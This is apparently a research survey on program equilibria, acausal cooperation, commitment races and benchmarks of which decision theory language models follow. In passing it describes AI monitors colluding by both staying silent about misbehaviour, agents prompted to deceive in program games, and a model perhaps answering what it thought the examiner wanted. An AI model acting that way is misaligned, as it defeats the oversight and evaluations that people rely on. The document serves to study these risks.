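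When two of these programs meet, every run has a chance ε of ending the chain. A chain therefore lasts 1/ε runs on average, or 20 if ε is 5%. The last run returns "cooperate" and all the earlier ones copy it, so both programs always cooperate and get 1 each.

Could another program do better against it? Let q be the probability that the other program cooperates when it faces ε-grounded FairBot. Then ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. In this game, a player gains 2 if its opponent cooperates and pays 1 if it cooperates itself, so the other program's expected payoff is

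2[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q

If ε is below one half, this increases with q and reaches its maximum of 1 when q is 1. So no program can get more than 1, and two ε-grounded FairBots are in equilibrium. With ε at 5%, a program that always defects gets only 0.10. The ε-grounded FairBot loses 0.05 on average to it, whereas the proof-based FairBot would lose nothing.

Like the simulated forecasts described earlier, this works only if the opponent can't tell a simulation from the real game. If it could, it would cooperate in the simulation, defect in the real game and get 2.

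Developers don't all have to choose the same method. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that an ε-grounded FairBot and a proof-based one also form a cooperative equilibrium. Simulation works less well with more than two players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that if each run has to simulate two others, it starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. When ε is 5%, that average is 1.9, so the number of simulations tends to keep growing.

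### Limits on proof length

A runnable FairBot has to stop searching at some proof length k. Two such FairBots still cooperate if k is large enough, because Löb's theorem has a version for proofs of limited length. Proving that another program's search will fail is harder for a program. Duclaux and colleagues show why with AntiBot, which searches for a proof of length k or less that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

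1. If AntiBot found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof would have a false conclusion. So if the formal system is reliable, the search fails and AntiBot defects.
2. Suppose that whenever a search up to length k fails, a proof of length k or less can establish what the program does as a result. Then there is such a proof that AntiBot defects.
3. AntiBot would find that proof and cooperate, which contradicts step 1.

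Proving what follows from a failed search can therefore take a longer proof than the search itself allowed. This can prevent cooperation with a program that is in fact cooperative. One of Duclaux and colleagues' programs defects if it can prove that its opponent is CUPOD, and otherwise cooperates. It cooperates with FairBot because its search for such a proof fails, but FairBot may not be able to prove this within its own limit. Whether FairBot cooperates depends on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs of consistency have to be.

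Ordinary programs are even harder to analyze. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which anyone could enter a program that received its opponent's code. The top three programs ignored the code and played at random.

### Many equilibria

Programs that read each other can also sustain outcomes that are much less fair than mutual cooperation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a "folk theorem" for program games. Roughly, any achievable combination of average payoffs can be an equilibrium if each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself on its own.

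Suppose one company submits a program called Greedy, and another submits one called Meek. Greedy cooperates with Meek 70% of the time and defects against everything else. Meek always cooperates with Greedy and defects against everything else. Greedy gets 1.3 on average and Meek gets 0.4. Neither company can gain by switching, because its opponent would defect against any other program, which would get 0 at most. Each company would rather be the one that submits Greedy, but if both do, both get 0. Barasz and colleagues list this kind of bargaining as an open problem, since FairBot and PrudentBot don't provide a way to choose between agreements.

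Duclaux and colleagues found 21 extreme equilibria (roughly, those from which one can construct the others) among eight programs in a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. The equilibria fall into three groups. Both players always cooperate in the first group and always defect in the second. The third contains a single equilibrium, in which both cooperate in 11 games out of 18 and each player's expected payoff is 1.5.

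The researchers then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. With one set of programs, every randomly chosen starting population ended in full cooperation. With a set of ten programs, 97.5% did. However, the researchers chose which programs could compete. Also, two companies that each submit a program once have no long selection process to bring them to the same equilibrium.

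Cooperation also depends on how much each program can observe about the other. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, the only pure equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which here means mutual defection. In their simulations, cooperation mostly increased as the programs had more information about each other. They consider this a risk for AI oversight, because two systems that are supposed to report each other's misbehavior could cooperate by both staying silent.

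### If the formal system is inconsistent

FairBot is safe from exploitation only if its formal system is reliable. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates. FairBot and PrudentBot would then cooperate with every opponent. Few mathematicians expect Peano arithmetic to be inconsistent, but a bug that made a program accept invalid proofs could have the same effect.

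transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search*, proposes a program that looks through proofs for two conclusions at once, "I should cooperate" and "I should defect", and acts on whichever it finds first. If arithmetic were inconsistent, both conclusions would have proofs, so the choice would depend on the order of the search.

The post's version of FairBot should cooperate if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates. It should defect if a proof of its opponent's defection comes before any proof of its own defection. This program cooperates with itself and with CooperateBot, and defects against DefectBot. The author found the two conditions by having a computer try many possibilities, and admits having no rationale for them.

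This removes the automatic cooperation but doesn't make the program safe in an inconsistent system, because the first proof it finds might still lead it to cooperate with DefectBot. The program also runs forever if it finds neither proof. A usable version would need a time limit and a default action, and a default of defecting already protects FairBot when it can't find a proof.

### Experiments with language models

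Language models can predict what a program will do without proving it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested models on 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The task was to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right for 87.6% of the programs, and for 84.2% after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Newer models may well do better. But this task is easier than FairBot's, because the opponent always cooperates, whereas FairBot must work out how a program will respond to FairBot itself.

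In a second experiment, agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and for a coin-collecting game. The programs played for ten rounds, and then each agent could read the other's program and write a new one. The agents repeated this cycle ten times in each of ten runs. Some agents had instructions to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped.

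The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated natural selection among the three types, the plain payoff maximizers took over in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones.

These results are only weak evidence that language models find program equilibria, because players can cooperate in a repeated game by responding to each other's past moves, without reading any code. The programs used their opponents' code most in the first of the ten exchanges and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and often resembled tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

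Glass replaces code with strategies written in plain English. One player, the dictator, can share $60 equally or take all of it, and the dictator's strategy can depend on the text of the recipient's. Claude Opus 4.6 read both texts and decided what the dictator's strategy implied. Nine strategies played every pairing in both roles, with scores that gave each extra dollar less weight than the one before. Five of them show the pattern:

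| Strategy | Rule for the dictator | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the recipient would share with Mirror | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperative strategies, but not overly generous ones | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Treat recipients as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.65 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.43 |

When Mirror meets a copy of itself, its rule is consistent with both sharing and taking, and no Löb proof settles which it will do. Claude Opus 4.6 chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the judge and not to the strategy. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, respectively. The experiment therefore shows that these models interpret written strategies in much the same way, but not that an agent would follow its own published strategy when real money was at stake.

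Glass argues that causal reasoning about one decision at a time would recommend always taking, the strategy that earned the lowest score. But an author who follows CDT still has a reason to write a conditional strategy, because others will read it before they decide.

Even among conditional strategies, more than one result was stable. Glass simulated strong selection from 2,000 random starting populations. In 79.6% of cases, Cooperation coalition survived and Generous almost disappeared. In the other 20.4%, Chivalry survived and protected Generous by punishing the strategies that took from it.

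## Reasoning about agents one cannot affect

Programs that read each other's code can make their cooperation conditional on what they read. Players who can't read each other's code, talk or meet again have only their knowledge of how the others are likely to reason. In 1983, the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter ran a prisoner's dilemma by letter and telephone for his *Scientific American* column to test whether that knowledge was enough for players to cooperate.

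### Hofstadter's game

Hofstadter reprints the column in *Sanity and Survival* (1985). He asked twenty friends to each choose one letter, C to cooperate or D to defect, as their move against all nineteen others. In each game, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a lone defector got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each player would therefore earn $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all twenty defected. He told the players to maximize their own winnings and to consult nobody.

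Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while six cooperated and earned $15 each. Hofstadter had expected most of them to cooperate. Even the cooperators he quotes didn't give the reason he had hoped for. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want to be recorded in an international journal as a defector.

His reason was *superrationality*. If reasoning alone settles the question, everyone who reasons correctly will reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren who have never met will both get 39 dividing 507 by 13. The only possible results are then twenty Cs or twenty Ds, and every player prefers twenty Cs. Fourny (2017) describes this as reasoning only on the diagonal of the payoff table, where the players make the same choice. The result need not be a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which nobody could gain by changing only their own move.

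One of the defectors, Scott Buresh, came close to this argument. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and predicted that six or seven people would cooperate. He then calculated that he would earn more by defecting against them. He had assumed that the others shared his inclinations, but he didn't consider that they could do the same calculation.

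However, the comparison with division does not show that players should answer C. A causal decision theorist can agree that all rational players give the same answer and still hold that the answer is D. A player who expects everyone to answer alike can conclude that she should answer C only if she treats her answer as evidence of the others' answers, as in EDT, or as the output of reasoning that they share, as in FDT.

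Players who reason alike can still act differently. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, twenty people can each send a telegram to claim a billion dollars, but nobody gets anything unless exactly one telegram arrives. Superrational players would each roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if a particular number came up. Exactly one telegram would arrive about 38% of the time, giving each player nearly a 2% chance of the prize. This works only if players who roll other numbers hold back, although once they have rolled, they have nothing to lose by sending a telegram.

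Similarity can also spread distrust. The mathematician Bob Wolf, a friend of Hofstadter's, imagined twenty people with a button each. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anybody does, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining has the higher expected payoff only if there is more than a 10% chance that all nineteen others will refrain. If they act independently, each must be at least 88.6% likely to do so. A player who slightly doubts the others should expect them to have the same doubt, which gives her more reason to doubt them, and so on until everyone pushes. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt".

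### The argument for cooperating at a distance

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applies superrationality to agents so far away that no signal will ever pass between them. Oesterheld argues that if we take their values into account, they are more likely to take ours into account. Researchers now call the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published the paper, lists later work in its *Overview* but says that the subject is not currently a research priority for it.

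The argument's first premise is that such agents exist. The universe probably extends far beyond the part we can observe, and Oesterheld cites the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who in 2003 called an infinite universe the simplest and most popular model. Oesterheld adds that someone who is only 50% confident in a large universe should still act mostly as if it were large, because her choice matters more if many other agents' choices are linked to it. This doesn't work for someone who wants to raise average welfare, since one person affects the average more in a small universe. Another difficulty is that total welfare is infinite in an infinite universe. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) avoids this by assuming a finite number of agents, although Treutlein thinks an infinite universe is the most likely kind to contain enough of them.

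The second premise is that some of these agents make choices linked to ours even though they want different things. If everyone who reasoned like us also shared our values, we would have nothing to trade. Oesterheld argues that a decision theory tells an agent how to pursue its goals, whatever they are. In his example, twenty sadists who play a similar game, with hours to spend torturing someone as the prize, have the same reason to cooperate as players who want money.

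We must also be able to guess what the distant agents value. Oesterheld suggests that studying biological and cultural evolution can support rough guesses, and points out that people help each other all the time without an exact description of each other's goals. The usefulness of a rough guess depends on how values are distributed. If they vary continuously, acting on a slightly wrong guess helps a slightly different group from the one we intended. If they form small, isolated clusters, it may help nobody. We cannot help agents who care only about what happens on their own planet, however accurately we guess their values.

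Finally, there must be gains from trade. Suppose one agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives where hardly any is left. Another agent, far away, cares only about art and lives in a world full of both art and suffering. Each could do a great deal for the other's values while sacrificing little of its own. An agent can also help others who could never help it, because its choice is evidence that agents who can help it will reason in the same way.

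### Keeping or sharing

Suppose two distant agents can each produce either 10 units of value for itself or 7 for itself and 7 for the other. An agent's total depends on both choices:

| | The other keeps | The other shares |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps | 10 | 17 |
| Agent shares | 7 | 14 |

Let p be the probability that the other shares if this agent shares, and q the probability that it shares if this agent keeps. Sharing is worth 7 + 7p and keeping is worth 10 + 7q, so sharing is better when

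p − q > 3/7

or about 0.43. If the two agents match equally often whichever choice this one makes, they must match more than 5/7 of the time, which agrees with the general formula for twins.

Under CDT, p and q are equal because neither agent can affect the other, and keeping is always better by 3. A CDT agent facing a future Predictor might commit to one-boxing, but Oesterheld points out that such commitments don't extend to distant agents, because those agents won't be made by copying it.

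EDT recommends sharing if the link is strong enough. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.3, for example, sharing is worth 12.6 and keeping 12.1.

FDT counts only the part of the link that comes from the two agents computing the same function. Suppose p and q differ by 0.5, with 0.2 of that arising because both agents evolved in social groups that made them generous, and 0.3 coming from shared reasoning. The 0.2 is like the smoking lesion, so FDT ignores it. An agent that shares then gains 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 and gives up 3, so FDT recommends keeping.

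### How strong the link has to be

Few distant agents would be similar enough to satisfy p − q > 3/7. Oesterheld replies that the correlation with each one can be weak if there are enough of them. If one agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others one percentage point more likely to cooperate, it can expect ten million more of them to cooperate.

But the number of distant agents doesn't by itself determine whether an agent should share, because its choice is also linked to the choices of distant agents with the same values. If it shares, it can expect more of them to share too, and each one that does produces 3 fewer units for those values. Suppose a million agents have its values and a million have different values, and that if it shares, the probability of sharing is 2 percentage points higher for each agent in the first group and 1 point higher for each in the second. It can then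 expect 20,000 more agents in the first group to share, which means 60,000 fewer units for its values, and 10,000 more in the second, which means 70,000 more units. The expected net gain is 10,000 units, minus the 3 units it gives up by sharing.

With equal numbers in the two groups, sharing is better if

(link to agents with other values) / (link to agents with the same values) > 3/7

The recommendation would be the same if both links were a hundred times weaker, but if only the link to the second group fell, from 1% to 0.8%, the gain would be just 56,000 and keeping would be better. Treutlein's model has the same structure. For a large population, it compares what agents with other values would contribute with what agents with the same values would give up, weighting each by how common the agent believes that kind to be.

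The serious objection is therefore that an agent may be linked almost entirely to near-copies of itself, who mostly share its values. Oesterheld doubts this because agents with very different minds and goals could use the same decision theory. That is plausible, but we still don't know whether the ratio is closer to 0.1 or 0.9. An agent couldn't learn the ratio from experience either, since it never finds out what the distant agents did.

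Links could also be negative if some agents tend to do the opposite of what we do. Oesterheld thinks this is unlikely and notes that negative links can't dominate a large group. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always match.

### What learning does to the link

Once an agent has better evidence about the other agents, its own choice gives it less information about them. In one of Oesterheld's stories, a player in a game like Hofstadter's is about to mail her decision to cooperate when she is stopped by the postal worker, who can predict the players almost perfectly. He says that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her own choice is now almost no evidence about theirs, so EDT recommends defecting. It would also have recommended defecting if he had said that they would all cooperate. He gives every player a similar forecast, and nearly all of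 them defect, so they all end up poorer than if he had said nothing.

People seem to respond to such information. In experiments that the psychologists Shafir and Tversky began in 1992, 97% of people defected in a prisoner's dilemma when they knew that the other player had defected, and 84% when they knew that the other had cooperated. When they didn't know, only 63% defected. Oesterheld sees this as some evidence that people treat their own choice as a sign of the other player's, but he acknowledges that the standard explanation is irrationality.

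An agent's choice can remain evidence about what distant agents choose because no news of their choices reaches it. But an advanced civilization might learn enough about how intelligent life develops to estimate that, say, 5% of distant agents share. Its own choice would then barely change the estimate. Oesterheld recommends being updateless about such information. This preserves the evidential link only if the other agents are updateless too, and it brings back the problem of choosing a prior.

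### Agreeing on terms without contact

In the keeping and sharing example, both agents have the same two options, so they can easily see what cooperation would involve. When their positions differ, they must also work out how much each should give. Treutlein illustrates this with Alice, who has 10 units of a resource, and Bob, who has 5. Each can spend on Alice's goals or on Bob's. Alice gets one unit of utility for each unit that either of them spends on her goals. Bob gets √(2x) from each agent who spends x units on his goals, so the first few units from each do him the most good.

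If both spend everything on themselves, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. If each instead spends x on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's,

Alice gets 15 − 2x, and Bob gets 2√(2x)

Neither Alice nor Bob is worse off than before if x is from 1.25 to 2.5. Alice gets all the gain at 1.25, and Bob gets all of it at 2.5. They have to choose a point in between without talking.

Treutlein suggests the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximizes the product of the two players' gains over what they would get with no deal. Here x is about 1.85, Alice gets 11.31 and Bob gets 3.84. It is the only solution that satisfies a few simple axioms, so agents who have never met might each expect the other to think of it. Agents could also rescale everyone's utilities by a fixed rule and maximize the total, but this can leave some of them worse off than with no deal. Under one such rule, a millionaire who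 traded with a beggar would have to spend half of her money on the beggar's goals and get little back.

Two agents can both gain from a deal even if they assume different terms. Suppose Alice assumes the terms that are best for her and spends 1.25 on Bob, while Bob assumes the terms that are best for him and spends 2.5 on himself. Alice gets 11.25 and Bob about 3.82, so both do better than with no deal. This works because each person's contribution adds to the other's. It can fail for a goal such as having someone, somewhere, prove a particular theorem, because agents who don't coordinate may all prove it or all leave it to someone else.

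Unlike distant agents, Alice and Bob also each know that the other exists. In Treutlein's square-root model, the gains from trade are roughly proportional to the square of each side's confidence in the other, because a less confident side gives less and also expects less in return. In a larger group, some members may do better by leaving the general bargain and making one among themselves.

*Acausal trade* usually refers to a more demanding kind of cooperation, in which each agent models the other in detail and cooperates only if it concludes that the other would do the same. FairBot uses a similar method, but it is given the other agent's code, whereas here each agent must work out for itself what the other is like. Treutlein thinks that probably only superhuman AI systems could do this, and that humans might manage cooperation based on similarity.

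But he doesn't think there is a sharp line between the two. To predict what a similar agent would do in a different position, an agent has to predict how the other agent will predict its own behavior. So what it should believe about the other agent depends partly on how it has committed itself to respond. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, gave this as one of his reasons for doubting that the idea has practical implications for humans.

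### Threats

If an agent's policy can attract help from others, it can also attract threats. Suppose an extortionist demands $20 and threatens to do $100 of damage, which would cost him $5 to carry out. If the victim gives in with probability g, his expected profit from making the threat is

20g − 5(1 − g)

This is positive only if g is above 20%. A victim who is known to give in more often than that invites the threat.

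Once the threat has arrived, if the extortionist is certain to carry it out, paying costs $20 and refusing costs $100. CDT and EDT both recommend paying, unless the payment would encourage more threats later. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents "resist extortion in blackmail dilemmas". An FDT agent considers how its policy affects whether it receives a threat. If the extortionist makes threats only when he forecasts payment, an agent that would pay loses $20, while one that would refuse loses nothing because it is not threatened.

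Refusing can be the better policy even if the extortionist's forecasts are imperfect. If he always threatens agents that would pay, refusing is better as long as he threatens fewer than a fifth of those that would refuse. But if he threatens everyone without making a forecast, refusing costs $100 and paying costs $20, so FDT recommends paying. FDT agents therefore refuse threats only when a policy of refusing would deter enough of the people who might threaten them.

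A distant extortionist can't send a message or see whether the victim obeys. His threat can work only if the victim imagines him, works out what he would demand and does it. If the victim's policy is to ignore such threats, the extortionist has no reason to adopt one. Treutlein therefore thinks that coercion shouldn't matter between distant agents, but he allows that it might, for the same reason that bargaining does. In bargaining theory, a player can get better terms by planning to do something harmful if no deal is reached. Treutlein shows that if the Nash bargaining solution takes such plans as its starting point, a player can end up worse off than if everyone had pursued their own goals.

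### Commitment races

An extortionist may also see the advantage of a firm policy. Carrying out a threat costs him $5 and gains him nothing, so the victim has reason to believe the threat only if he is committed to carrying it out. He could commit to making threats and carrying them out whatever he predicts about the victim. A victim who knows this does better by paying, unless she has already committed to refusing. Each side therefore wants to be the one whose commitment the other must take as given. Daniel Kokotajlo called this the *commitment races problem* in 2019.

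Suppose two agents, neither of them an extortionist, are dividing a resource. If both accept an even split, they get 6 each. If one demands more and the other yields, they get 9 and 3. If both demand more, they fight and both get nothing. An agent that is sure the other will demand more should yield, because 3 is better than 0. So each would like to commit to demanding more and have the other learn of the commitment before deciding.

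If agent A will accurately predict agent B's commitment and adjust to it, B has the advantage even if it acts a year later than A. A can avoid adjusting by committing before it has thought about B. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit when it knows least about the other, and if both do so, they get nothing. Being updateless doesn't prevent this. Two updateless agents may each commit to demanding more because, given their priors, the other would probably yield, and each may stick to its demand after learning that the other has done the same.

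Exact twins would avoid the fight, since they would compare 6 each with 0 each and accept the even split. The danger is greatest for agents that can predict each other but reason differently, especially if they disagree about what is fair. Each may then see the other's demand as extortion and refuse it for the reasons FDT's defenders give.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A change is a *Pareto improvement* if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In 2021, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed *safe Pareto improvements* for people who delegate a negotiation to agents such as AI systems. The people change their agents' instructions in a way that is guaranteed to leave nobody worse off than the original instructions would have, even if they don't know how the original negotiation would have gone.

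Making fights less destructive can leave both sides worse off in the division problem. In the original game, a fight leaves each side with 0, and demanding more is as good as yielding for an agent that expects the other to demand more with probability 50%. If both demand more with that probability, they fight in 25% of cases and get 4.5 each on average. If a fight instead leaves each side with 2, each demands more with probability 75%. They then fight in 56% of cases and get only 3.75 each on average.

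A safe Pareto improvement avoids this by keeping the agents' behavior the same. Both sides instruct their agents to negotiate exactly as they would if a fight destroyed everything, and to settle any fight in the less harmful way. The agents still fight in a quarter of cases, but each side now gets 5 on average.

The same method can make threats less harmful. Suppose a company's agent would sometimes pay $20 to stop an extortionist from deleting a valuable database. The company could give the agent a *surrogate goal*, so that it values a worthless decoy file as much as the database and responds the same way to threats against either. The extortionist can then expect the same payments whichever he threatens. If he slightly prefers to threaten the decoy, perhaps because deleting it is less likely to bring in the police, the company loses only the decoy when the agent refuses to pay.

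This protects the company from the damage but not from the demands. The agent must pay to save the decoy as often as it would have paid to save the database, or the extortionist will go back to threatening the database. The extortionist must also be able to check that the agent will pay, which is difficult with a language model and impossible with an agent he can never observe. A company that notices the decoy is worthless will be tempted to tell its agent to stop paying.

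A safe Pareto improvement also doesn't determine who gets the larger share. Several improvements may be available, such as one that leaves the two sides with 2 each after a fight and another that leaves them with 1 and 2.5. Each side would then prefer a different one, and they could race to commit to their favorites.

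## Testing which theory a language model follows

To learn how a language model will treat its copies and its Predictors, a developer has to test it. Tests can measure three things. A model's *capability* is how well it can work out what a theory recommends. Its *attitude* is the answer it gives when someone asks what an agent should do. Its *behavior* is what it does when its choice has consequences. A model might correctly explain that EDT recommends cooperation between near-copies, and describe EDT as convincing. But if two competing airlines each asked it whether to undercut the other, it might still advise both to do so, because neither had mentioned decision theory.

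### DTBench and a score of 98%

DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark), from a team at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, mainly tests capability. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, it has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Caspar Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, and a second expert checked each one, so a perfect model should score close to 100%. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and don't count towards the score.

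Random guessing scores 40%, which makes middling results look better than they are. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest will score about 70%.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of DTBench's capability questions correctly, making about eight errors. These questions make up 20% of the index, which measures reasoning on questions that experiments can't easily settle. Another 20% tests consistency, such as whether a model ever rates "A and B" as more probable than A alone. The remaining 60% measures how closely a model's ratings of arguments about philosophy and AI risk match those of human experts. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score, 73.6. Cooper and colleagues estimate the highest achievable score at about 91.

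The DTBench result shows that the best models can apply the standard theories to short, clearly described problems. If one of these models takes both boxes, it probably hasn't misunderstood what EDT recommends. But the benchmark can no longer rank the best models by capability, and it doesn't measure which theory they will use. Its questions also present a decision problem and list the options, whereas a purchasing agent would have to notice for itself that the seller's pricing program runs on the same model. The dataset dates from 2024, so newer models may have seen some of the questions in training.

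Working out what a theory recommends is also easier than judging whether the theory is right. Cooper and colleagues found that even the best models scored well below the ceiling on the part of the index about judging arguments.

### Seven models and a smaller prize

Early in 2026, a blogger asked seven models for their "personal" answers to Newcomb's problem, and all seven chose one box. Four of the models came from American companies (Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2) and three from Chinese ones (Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2).

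The blogger then asked whether they would change their answers if the closed box might hold $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. If the Predictor has accuracy a for both choices, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when

1,001a > 1,001(1 − a) + 1,000

or a is above about 99.95%. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Gemini kept its answer but became much less confident, and Qwen declined to give a personal answer when the blogger asked it again.

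DeepSeek assumed that the Predictor was 99% accurate and calculated that two-boxing was better. Grok calculated about $990 for one box and $1,010 for both, but still took one. The blogger thought this made Grok's choice look more principled. But at 99% accuracy, EDT and FDT both recommend two boxes in this case, as CDT does. A model that followed EDT or FDT would have switched to two boxes, so Grok seems to have repeated the answer "one box" without following a theory that supports it.

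The blogger's question didn't specify how accurate the Predictor is, so the models that didn't switch may have answered as if it never makes a mistake. In that case, one-boxing is still better by $1.

The blogger also asked about the smoking lesion. Every model that answered chose to smoke, although Kimi was not very confident. FDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking, but EDT with the tickle defence can too.

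This was an informal survey, and the blogger acknowledged most of its weaknesses. Each result rests on one or a few conversations. The word "personal" may have influenced the answers, and it led Qwen to refuse some questions. The blogger used their own Claude and ChatGPT accounts, which may have stored preferences, though anonymous attempts gave about the same results. The later questions came in the same conversations as the earlier ones, so a model's earlier answers could have made its later ones more consistent with them.

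Small changes in a prompt's wording can reverse a model's answer. In another informal test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes under the default prompt, but one box when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers. In its first answer, the model may therefore have been partly reporting what experts think.

### The questions put to Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 on DTBench and published the results in the model's system card, a report on its pre-release tests. The blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 1* quotes the relevant section and includes a discussion with members of the DTBench team, who also ran the questions themselves. Anthropic found that models that were better at decision theory also tended to agree more with EDT, as the DTBench team had found with earlier models.

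*Opus 4.7 Part 1* objects that these questions can't test for FDT directly. It also reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of FDT's inventors, suggested a skilled tester could still look for FDT's pattern of answers to the classic problems, such as one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion. When asked directly, Opus 4.7 says it doesn't endorse EDT. A member of the DTBench team replied that EDT and FDT give the same answer to almost all of the questions, so the trend could equally be towards FDT. The dataset has very few problems like the smoking lesion because EDT's defenders deny that EDT recommends not smoking in realistic versions.

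In a single run by the DTBench team, Opus 4.7 departed from EDT on eight questions, but its answers to them aren't clear evidence that it follows FDT either. Two were cases like XOR blackmail, where FDT disagrees with EDT. On the other six, EDT, FDT and UDT all agree, and Opus 4.7 gave a different answer. For instance, it agreed that Newcomb's problem shows that being rational is sometimes bad for you.

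Emery Cooper, who had checked DTBench's answers, then analyzed repeated runs. Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT on 17 questions, excluding those that also test something other than decision theory. By Cooper's count, EDT and FDT agree on 13 of the 17, so most of these disagreements with EDT are not evidence that the model follows FDT.

One question that Cooper set aside is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer called Alice when it notices that her training program will produce an agent that behaves more as CDT recommends than as EDT recommends. Opus 4.7 answered no in all four runs. In the dataset, this is the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could also think that Alice doesn't need a warning.

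Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Anthropic's models agreed with EDT more, and were more capable, when they spent more computation on each answer. (Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.) Anthropic also found 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, Mythos 5 concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose the answer they shared. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT instead, and it chose FDT's answer in 10.

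This is the best evidence so far that a model favors FDT over EDT, but it comes from only 12 transcripts. Anthropic had no expert labels for what FDT recommends on these questions, so the count relies on Mythos 5's own view of the theory. The count also covers only transcripts in which the model brought up FDT or a related theory, and a model that brings up a theory may be more inclined to follow it.

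In one transcript, Mythos 5 considered a version of XOR blackmail with a demand for $100 million and a possible scandal that would cost $150 million. It worked out that EDT recommends paying and that CDT and FDT recommend refusing. It then recognized the puzzle, named Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled that they favor refusing, and wrote that the "expected answer" was no. Mythos 5 may have been persuaded by their argument, or it may have been trying to give the answer it thought the examiner wanted. The prompt made that answer easier to guess by describing the problem as one from the literature.

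The link between capability and attitude varies by developer. The DTBench team later found that the correlation between capability and rejecting CDT's answers was about 0.8 across all the models, but 0.97 among Anthropic's and only 0.55 among OpenAI's. In their original study, the team had considered whether all models lean towards EDT equally and the better ones just apply it more reliably. They compared models' answers about the same scenario and found that, for reasons they don't know, general capability in decision theory still predicted agreement with EDT after they allowed for how well each model understood that scenario.

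### Telling a model how similar the other player is

The attitude questions mostly ask for a recommendation. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* instead had nine models choose a move in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with instructions to maximize their own points. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0. These are the payoffs of the small game used earlier, with 1 added to each.

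The prompt gave a similarity score, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. It explained that the score measured how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions when they face the same strategic problem. It also said that the other agent could see the score. Each model then gave its probability of cooperating, and the researchers averaged ten answers at each score.

| Model | How often it cooperated |
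|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | Never, even at a score of 100% |
| GPT-4o | Some of the time at every score, rising slowly |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then falling to 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Never at a score of 0%, and always once the score reached a point between 60% and 80% |

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. So the six models in the bottom row cooperated in response to the information about similarity.

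Whether EDT recommends cooperating at a score of, say, 70% depends on what the score means. If it is the probability that the two players' moves match, cooperating is better only above 75%. In the researchers' model, the score b is instead the chance that the other player will switch from defecting to cooperating if this one does. Otherwise, the other player keeps defecting. Cooperating is then worth 2b and defecting is worth 1, so the threshold is 50%.

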